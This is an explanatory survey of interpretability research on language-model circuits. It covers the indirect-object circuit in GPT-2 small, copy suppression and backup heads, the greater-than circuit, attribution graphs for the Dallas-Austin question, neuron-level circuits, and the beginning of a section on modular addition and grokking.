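Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, where they help mark the position of a repeated name instead of copying the word after it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this circuit from input to output in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". John is the subject and appears twice, while Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The team chose this task because it occurs in natural language and can be solved by a simple rule: find the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains.

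They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as probable. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of cases. But the logit difference doesn't account for the other words in the vocabulary, and the right name's average probability was only 49%.

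### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head affects the model's answer, but not whether it does so directly or by changing what a later head does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish these two cases.

Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) affects the answer by changing where head 9.9 attends. The method needs a second prompt from the same template with three different names, so that no name repeats. It then has three steps:

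1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give 8.6 its output from the second prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the query that 9.9 would compute from this.
3. Run the original prompt once more with 9.9 using the saved query, and let everything after it respond normally.

Any fall in the logit difference is the part of head 8.6's effect that passes through head 9.9's query. In step 2, the team let the MLP blocks respond to the change, so a "direct" path between two heads can still run through MLP blocks.

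"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the circuit backwards from the output. It first looks for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the names in the prompt.

### The 26 heads

The search produced 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" into the position after the first "John" |
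| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
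| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

The model detects the repetition at the second "John" by two routes. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, which the previous-token heads have marked as following "John". Both routes therefore depend on the position of the first "John".

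The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next word. On average they put about half of their attention on the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries. Patching the paths from all four S-inhibition heads at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The name movers then copy what they attend to. To test this, the team passed the model's internal representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

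The S-inhibition heads could be sending either of two messages: avoid the word "John", or avoid the place where the first "John" stood. To separate them, the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing only the message about the word cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the message about the position took it to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". An approximate formula fits all the combinations they tried:

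logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × word

where each term is +1 for the original message and −1 for the reversed one, and the word term is 0 for an unrelated name. The heads mostly pass along a pointer to a place in the text. Earlier work had not described induction heads as a source of such pointers, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they produce them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

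The team defined three criteria for checking the circuit as a whole. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference. F(C) is the same measure when only circuit C is working and every other head outputs its average over prompts with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar of the template but contain no information about which name is repeated.

Faithfulness asks whether |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

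A faithful circuit can still leave things out. If a model has two parallel mechanisms for the same job, a circuit with only one of them might reproduce the behaviour. A circuit is complete if it stays similar to the model when the same heads K are removed from both, meaning that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices of K, so the team tested a sample. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for sets with large differences found some where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

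Minimality tests whether each head is needed. A head passes if, for some set K of other heads, removing it along with K makes a noticeable difference compared with removing K alone. For example, with all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference, and two of the backup heads barely exceeded it.

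The team also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it did worse on completeness when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, which is a good reason not to judge a circuit by faithfulness alone. Both circuits did about equally badly under the adversarial search.

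A set of heads that is sufficient for a behaviour can also be much smaller than the set that takes part in it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched for the smallest set that passes the paper's own sufficiency test. At a threshold of 0.9, that set was three of the four S-inhibition heads, and no pair of heads in the model scored above 0.466.

The 26 heads do not do the task alone, because all the MLP blocks stayed active in these tests. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues said they did not understand the MLP blocks or why S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

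### Copy suppression

The negative name movers are a surprising part of the circuit because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function.

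Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" as the next word. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it in the same way. The suppression is unhelpful there because the copied word is correct, but over ordinary text it improves the model's predictions. "Negative name mover" was therefore too narrow a description. Head 10.7 also scored highest, among the heads McDougall and colleagues compared across several models, for suppressing the continuation of a repeated sequence of random tokens, a task with no names in it.

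The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting the token, that same token is the best match for the head's attention.

To see how much of the head's behaviour this covers, the team stripped out everything else. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. They then compared the stripped-down head with a full ablation of its direct effect on the output:

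share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the stripped-down head ÷ change with the ablation)

The result was 76.9%, averaged over web text rather than prompts chosen for one task. Few descriptions of a language model component have been tested so broadly, but this one leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained and does not predict when the head will act or how strongly.

GPT-2 Medium has similar heads. The same test of the attention weights picked out two of the three heads that most suppress the correct answer on the IOI task, but the team did not trace the mechanism there.

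### Heads that compensate for missing ones

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to break. They ran path patching again and found other heads now producing the answer. They labelled eight heads as backups. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The team suggested that the model had learned to tolerate missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units.

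McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed to this recovery, known as self-repair. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of it. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", these heads have nothing to suppress and stop lowering its logit, so this part of the recovery needs no special mechanism for coping with damage. The researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain it.

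The output of the name mover heads normally makes the backup heads attend less to the name. Without that output, they attend more to the name and copy it. It is less clear which part of the output they respond to. When the researchers removed the component of the output that directly predicts "Mary", most backup heads hardly changed.

A backup head could be like an emergency generator, which starts when the power fails, or it could be responding to the name movers all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish these by varying the name movers' signal gradually instead of removing it. They used a scale λ on which +1 is the normal signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9, −1 is the signal from a paired prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. An emergency response should stay flat and then jump, while a constant response should follow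 a straight line:

contribution of a later head = its own part + γ × λ

Seven of the ten later heads the researchers tested followed the line, and γ was negative for all seven. Each of these heads supports the right answer less as the name movers' signal gets stronger, even in the undamaged model. Of the other three, the negative head 11.10 had a curved response, which became linear once the researchers also controlled 10.7, the head through which it gets much of its information.

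The test covered only ten heads in one model, and the details of the result depend on the method. When Ahmad and colleagues left the normal run out of the fit, two of the seven heads no longer qualified. Still, the result fits well with the attention patterns McDougall's team saw. The effect of ablating a head can be a poor guide to what it does in the intact model, because the ablation also changes how the rest of the model behaves.

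### Reuse in GPT-2 Medium

Finding the circuit for one kind of sentence is of limited use if the model has a separate circuit for every other kind. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the IOI task with the Colored Objects task, in which a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small performs poorly on Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 Medium and first looked for the IOI circuit there.

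They found all the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 Medium, with one difference. Its negative mover, head 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the wrong name, which helps with the task. It was the most important head for the logit difference.

The Colored Objects task uses many of the same heads. Induction and duplicate-token heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy one of the colours. Of the 32 heads that ranked as important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Only the IOI task relied on three inhibition heads and the negative mover, while Colored Objects used three "content gatherer" heads, which carry information about the question to the last position. Blocking the content gatherers cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours, while blocking three random heads made no difference.

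The inhibition heads were active on the Colored Objects task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the wrong colours. This raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to direct the heads' attention to the wrong colours. A head that makes whatever it attends to a less likely answer will naturally help under those conditions. Better evidence comes from the inhibition heads, which raised accuracy to 81.5% on their own. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer, as the account of the IOI circuit predicts.

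High overlap between circuits may be normal, even for unrelated tasks, so it is hard to know how surprising the 78% is. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five newer models. With one method, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, and removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, that gap was 5.4 points.

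However, much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found came from MLP blocks, while Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also pointed out that GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. The case for reuse depends more on the same heads doing the same jobs than on the percentage of overlap.

### When both names are repeated

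The rule of discarding repeated names does not determine the answer if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this case by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

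The circuit description correctly predicted which change would hurt performance. But GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 77% of the time, even though the stated rule left nothing to output. Nainani and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, arguing that the circuit as described should fail on some variants of the prompt where the model does not.

One reply is that the three-step rule only summarizes what the heads do. Heads send signals of varying strength, and a weaker signal against "Mary" need not cancel a stronger one against "John". On these prompts the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of both names, which they never did on the prompts the team had used to find the circuit. The list of heads may therefore describe the model more accurately than the rule does. But Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model gets these prompts right, so this explanation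 is untested.

### Scores that depend on the ablation method

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness of the 26 heads on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. The circuit scored 0.956 when the other heads output their averages, 0.906 when they output constants trained to preserve the model's predictions, and 0.644 when they output activations from another prompt with three different names.

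The choice can reverse which circuit scores higher. A circuit found by an automated method scored higher than the hand-built circuit of 26 heads with activations from another prompt (0.887 against 0.644), but lower with trained constants (0.869 against 0.906). This is awkward because researchers treat the hand-built circuit as the correct answer when they evaluate such methods.

Researchers usually respond by reporting the ablation method along with the score, as Zhang and colleagues also recommend. A faithfulness score describes a circuit under one kind of ablation, and there are reasons to prefer some kinds over others. For example, replacing activations with their average over prompts from the same template keeps the grammar intact, whereas replacing them with activations from another prompt also brings in details of that prompt, which could disturb heads that are working properly.

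Replacing a name mover's output with its average can remove the signal on one prompt but push it well past its normal range on another. Ahmad and colleagues compared the average output with the head's values on pairs of prompts with opposite answers. The average fell outside the range between the two values in 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

### Patching a single direction

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching one direction in a layer's activations, rather than a whole component, can also mislead researchers about where a model stores information.

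Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations records which name is repeated, but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts read a second coordinate, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so neither coordinate carries the name to the output. If the activations are (1, 0) when John is repeated and (−1, 0) when Mary is, then patching the diagonal direction between the two coordinates from a Mary prompt into a John prompt turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This changes the second coordinate, so the model's answer may change. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model stores the name in the diagonal direction.

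Ahmad and colleagues say that this kind of patching may act through dormant parallel pathways, and note that other researchers dispute the claim. The problem affects the original evidence for the IOI circuit less, because Wang and colleagues patched the complete outputs of heads. In the example, replacing both coordinates at once gives (−1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged. The objection applies more strongly to attempts to find the position signal, or the name itself, in one direction within those outputs.

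### The prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong

Most of this work explains how GPT-2 small finds the right name. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (May 2026) looked for what distinguishes the prompts on which it fails. They ran the model on 300 IOI prompts and compared the activity of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features on the 61 it got wrong and the 239 it got right.

The failures were concentrated on prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of prompts with any of the other seven objects. The feature most closely associated with failure was number 17,491, which a public catalogue labels as relating to cryptographic keys. It was 56 times as active on failures as on successes. An obvious explanation is that the cryptographic meaning of "keys" interferes with the task.

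Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested that explanation in three ways, and none of the tests supported it. Removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier using the 100 most relevant features predicted failure no better than one using the layer's raw activations. When they generated new prompts with five random seeds, the failure rate for "keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, so the effect of the word is real. But feature 17,491 ranked first for only one seed, and the cause of the effect is still unknown.

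A prompt counted as a success only if the first word GPT-2 small wrote was the right name. Overall accuracy on this measure was 79.7%, which is not comparable with the earlier 99.3%, which came from comparing only the two names. A sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the owner" would count as a failure, so many of the 61 failures may not involve choosing the wrong person, the only kind of mistake the circuit is meant to explain.

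Zhang and colleagues studied the prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name, 884 out of 100,000. When they replaced the outputs of the heads outside the 26-head circuit with averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct answer. This disagreement has little effect on average faithfulness because the errors are so rare.

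They then searched for heads that would bring the errors back. Restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same size raised agreement on errors to 41% at best. Biasing the circuit towards the subject's name until it lost as many correct answers raised it to 20%.

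With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that these heads took from the object's position with the corresponding information for "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 cases. In 68 of these, the correction depended on a change in the S-inhibition heads, which changed their effect on the name movers. The object can therefore affect the choice between the names through the circuit's own heads, although the published description of the circuit treats objects as interchangeable. A second route, which alone reproduced 35 of the errors, runs through five heads in the first layer that alter how the model represents the right name before the name movers attend to it.

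## The greater-than and Dallas-Austin circuits, traced with attribution graphs

The circuit for indirect objects consists of attention heads, and the researchers who found it left the MLP blocks running without explaining them. Other tasks, such as choosing a number larger than an earlier one, depend heavily on those blocks. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explained why sparse autoencoders are not enough to trace a circuit through an MLP block. An autoencoder feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so the connection between two features depends on all of those neurons.

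A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole block. It takes the block's input and predicts its output using a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers can then follow a signal from feature to feature without going through the neurons.

### How an attribution graph is made

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

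predicted output of block *n* = sum, over layers *k* up to *n*, of (activations of layer *k*'s features) × (their output vectors for block *n*)

This simplifies the circuits, since a feature that matters in several layers needs to appear only once.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP block gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In tests on an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, not counting those that the original got wrong or answered very confidently.

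For a single prompt, the team can make the copy exact. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position, and freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream. Each feature's input is then a plain sum:

input to feature *t* = sum, over earlier nodes *s*, of (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

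Each term in the sum is one edge of the attribution graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the "Austin" feature's total input is 2.5, the "Texas" feature supplies most of it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes remain, so researchers label the features by reading text that activates them, and group features with similar roles by hand. According to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt.

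The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. To check the graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The usual method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer are bound to match the graph, and the model's final answer is a more independent test.

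### Error nodes

The corrections that make the copy exact appear in the graph as error nodes. Each one is the difference between an MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction at one layer and position. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so a researcher tracing a path backwards has to stop there. If an error node in layer 12 contributes most to "Austin", the researcher learns that something in that block mattered, but not what it was or what caused it.

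The replacement score measures how serious the problem is. It is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node. A replacement model that imitates the original more closely does not necessarily score higher. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint report on circuit tracing, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. One team retrained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap in predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

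Newer transcoders have improved the score somewhat. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary by layer within a fixed total, instead of giving each layer the same number. This raised the score by 0.04.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already traced a circuit through MLP blocks without transcoders. They gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Their main measure was

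probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of the start year and earlier years

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

The greater-than study used path patching, as in the work on indirect objects, with a second set of sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours end years after 32 favours those after 01 when it receives the altered sentence. If the component matters, this change makes impossible end years such as 1715 more likely.

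The greater-than circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks, numbered 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the probability of later years, while block 11 favours roughly the next 50 years, which would suit the length of a typical war or dynasty. Block 8 affects the output mainly through the other three blocks. Patching its direct path to the output reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later blocks reduced it by 39%.

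The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original, when the circuit received the normal sentences and the rest of the model received the altered ones. Swapping these inputs reduced it to −36.6%.

Hanna and colleagues then looked inside block 10. They could patch most of its 3,072 neurons with almost no effect, and no single neuron computed the comparison. Each neuron raises the scores of some years and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern, and its activation changes only the strength of that pattern. The correct pattern depends on the start year, so the comparison takes several neurons. For example, if one neuron raises years above 30 and fires for start years in the twenties, and another raises years above 50 and fires for start years in the forties, their combined output changes with the start year. The combined output of the ten most important neurons was a rough version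 of greater-than.

The circuit also handles price ranges, where it recovered 88.9% of the model's performance, and does most of the computation for continuing a rising list of years. But the name "greater-than circuit" is too broad. The circuit also activates on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts a later year. The circuit could solve "1732 is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 small uses other components for that prompt and repeats 32.

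It is also unclear how far the circuit does arithmetic. The inputs to the MLP blocks represent start years in numerical order, in what looks like a number line, but removing the directions that carried this order barely changed performance. The team concluded that the mechanism was somewhere between a memorised table and a general method for handling numbers.

### Goodfire's re-tracing

The greater-than circuit was a good test for cross-layer transcoders because it relies on MLP blocks and researchers already knew roughly how it worked. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They made an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. Then they varied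 the start year and recorded which end years each feature promoted.

The graph matched the original account on the main points. Many features linked the start year to the last position, and the most influential ones, often in later layers, promoted large numbers. In ordinary text, feature 425104 in layer 8 activates just before the larger years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. Goodfire found such features without the long series of patching experiments that the 2023 team needed.

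However, the individual features looked less tidy than the neurons. Feature 425104 mostly promotes years above 60 whatever the start year, so it can favour 62 even after a start year of 90. Feature 349410 contributes only when the start year is 11, and feature 402486 promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd start years. In ordinary text, it responds to words that join opposites, such as the "and" in "pros and cons".

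The 2023 analysis makes some of these differences less surprising. A transcoder feature, like a neuron, pushes the output in a fixed pattern that varies only in strength. No single feature could therefore compute greater-than, and other features might cancel an error such as promoting 62 after 90. Hanna and colleagues checked this for neurons by adding up the effects of the top ten. Goodfire examined its features one at a time and did not report such a sum or any test of switching features off.

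The choice of prompt also matters. The 2023 team ranked neurons over many start years, whereas Goodfire chose features using only 1711, which favours features specific to 11. Goodfire suggested that combining several prompts might produce a cleaner circuit. Without the earlier account, a feature that works only for 11 could easily have seemed an ordinary part of the mechanism. Knowing the circuit let Goodfire see that the tool had found the right region of the model but had divided the computation differently.

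### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph concerns a two-step question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have first worked out that the state was Texas, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

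The attribution graph contains evidence of both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capital cities. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The shortcut goes from Dallas to Austin without the Texas step.

The team then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

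For a stricter test, the researchers traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also tried places that were not US states, and for some of these the features had to be activated much more strongly to change the answer.

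The swap is good evidence for the middle step, because it should not produce Sacramento in a model that goes straight from Dallas to Austin. It is weaker evidence of how much that step contributes in normal use. The interventions multiply features by negative or large factors, which can push them well beyond their usual range, and the shortcut may contribute a fair amount to the answer when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues also described their examples as success cases, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

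### Replications, and a graph that includes attention

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method that works on models anyone can download. The Dallas prompt became a standard demonstration, and the public site Neuronpedia hosts graphs for it.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. They again found groups of features for Texas and California. Before the swap, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times the values they had on the Oakland prompt. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30.3%, and "Austin" fell to 8.7%.

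EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions of the tracing software. According to the joint report, they reproduced many of the original findings, though small models tended to have less interesting mechanisms than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several groups found the middle step, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one transcoder or one company's model. But they all knew about the step and were looking for it, so their hand-grouping of features is less independent than their interventions.

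All these graphs treat attention as fixed. They show that information about Texas moves to the last word of the prompt, but not why an attention head attended to the position it came from. This can leave out a lot of a circuit, as it would in the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend.

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, extended the method to attention using Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes how Lorsa replaces a layer's attention heads with a much larger set of simpler ones. Each writes in a single direction, and only a few are active for any token. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna showed a Dallas graph with these heads as extra nodes and announced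 support for such graphs on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the pairs of features at two positions that did most to make the head attend from one position to the other.

### One prompt at a time, and the number helix

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. The joint report calls such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Similarly, the Dallas graph doesn't explain how the model stores facts about states in general. Researchers have to compare many graphs to learn these general mechanisms. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) moves toward such comparisons by using a language model to label and group the nodes for 100 prompts about capitals.

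More graphs will not help if they all leave out the same thing, which may be happening with addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. If one full turn of the helix covers ten numbers, each number is 36 degrees further round than the last. The last digit of 36 + 59 can then be found by adding the angles for 6 and 9, which are 216 and 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5.

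Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. One path in the attribution graph handled the last digits, using a "lookup table" feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other paths estimated the size of the sum, and together the paths produced 95. Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92.

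The lookup features may partly reflect how transcoders are built. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. A single feature that detected every pair of digits summing to 5 would have to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four digits, so if the totals for the first two pairs are both high enough, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature would also fire for a wrong sum. A transcoder therefore needs features for narrower combinations first. Neurons face the same constraint, so the model also needs some intermediate step, but that step need not be a lookup table.

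The joint report says that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in this way. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the block's output with few active features, not for keeping neighbouring numbers close together. Fel and colleagues made a similar argument about curve detectors, where an ordinary autoencoder split one continuous loop into many features. The lookup features and the helix could therefore both be accurate, with each feature describing a piece of the helix. Goodfire raised the same possibility for its narrow greater-than features and proposed comparing them with the helix.

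### Circuits made of plain neurons

Researchers adopted autoencoders and transcoders largely because they expected circuits of neurons to be too big and muddled to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier comparisons with neurons were unfair. Those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, where the block's neurons are already mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

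The second change was a better way to estimate each neuron's influence. The usual method averages over a series of steps between two inputs, and is slow and noisy. The new method freezes the model's non-linear parts, much as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

They tested both changes on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model predicts "have" or "has". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference between the two verbs almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features with the same accuracy. Because neurons are part of the model itself, neuron circuits also need no extra network and have no error nodes.

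For a harder case, the researchers traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model. The method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

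This supports the two-step account more strongly than another transcoder would, because it uses a different model and does not depend on learned features. It is weaker evidence that neurons are as easy to understand as learned features. The researchers set aside most of the 257 neurons when they drew the circuit, and some of those they kept fit their group only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un". The numerical comparison was also with autoencoders, not with the cross-layer transcoders used for the original Dallas graph.

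Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups and labels the neurons automatically. On the Dallas question, intervening on a group labelled "capital city first token" moved 93.4% of the probability to "Texas", and intervening on one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. Intervening on several other groups with plausible labels, including "western state capitals", left "Austin" above 90%.

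## The modular addition circuit and its rival explanations

The circuits researchers have traced in language models explain how the models handle a few kinds of prompt, but leave most of the network unexplained. To find a complete explanation, researchers turned to a much smaller model, a transformer that only adds numbers modulo a prime. Adding modulo 7, for example, means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2.

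In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the prime 113 as the modulus, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the sums. Such a network is appealing because researchers know the right answer to every input and can run all of the inputs. It also takes so little compute to train that they can do so hundreds of times.

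The network soon got every training sum right but failed on the sums left out of training. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rapidly became almost perfect on those too. This delayed success, called grokking, also drew attention to the network, and the team hoped to explain it by working out what the network had learned.

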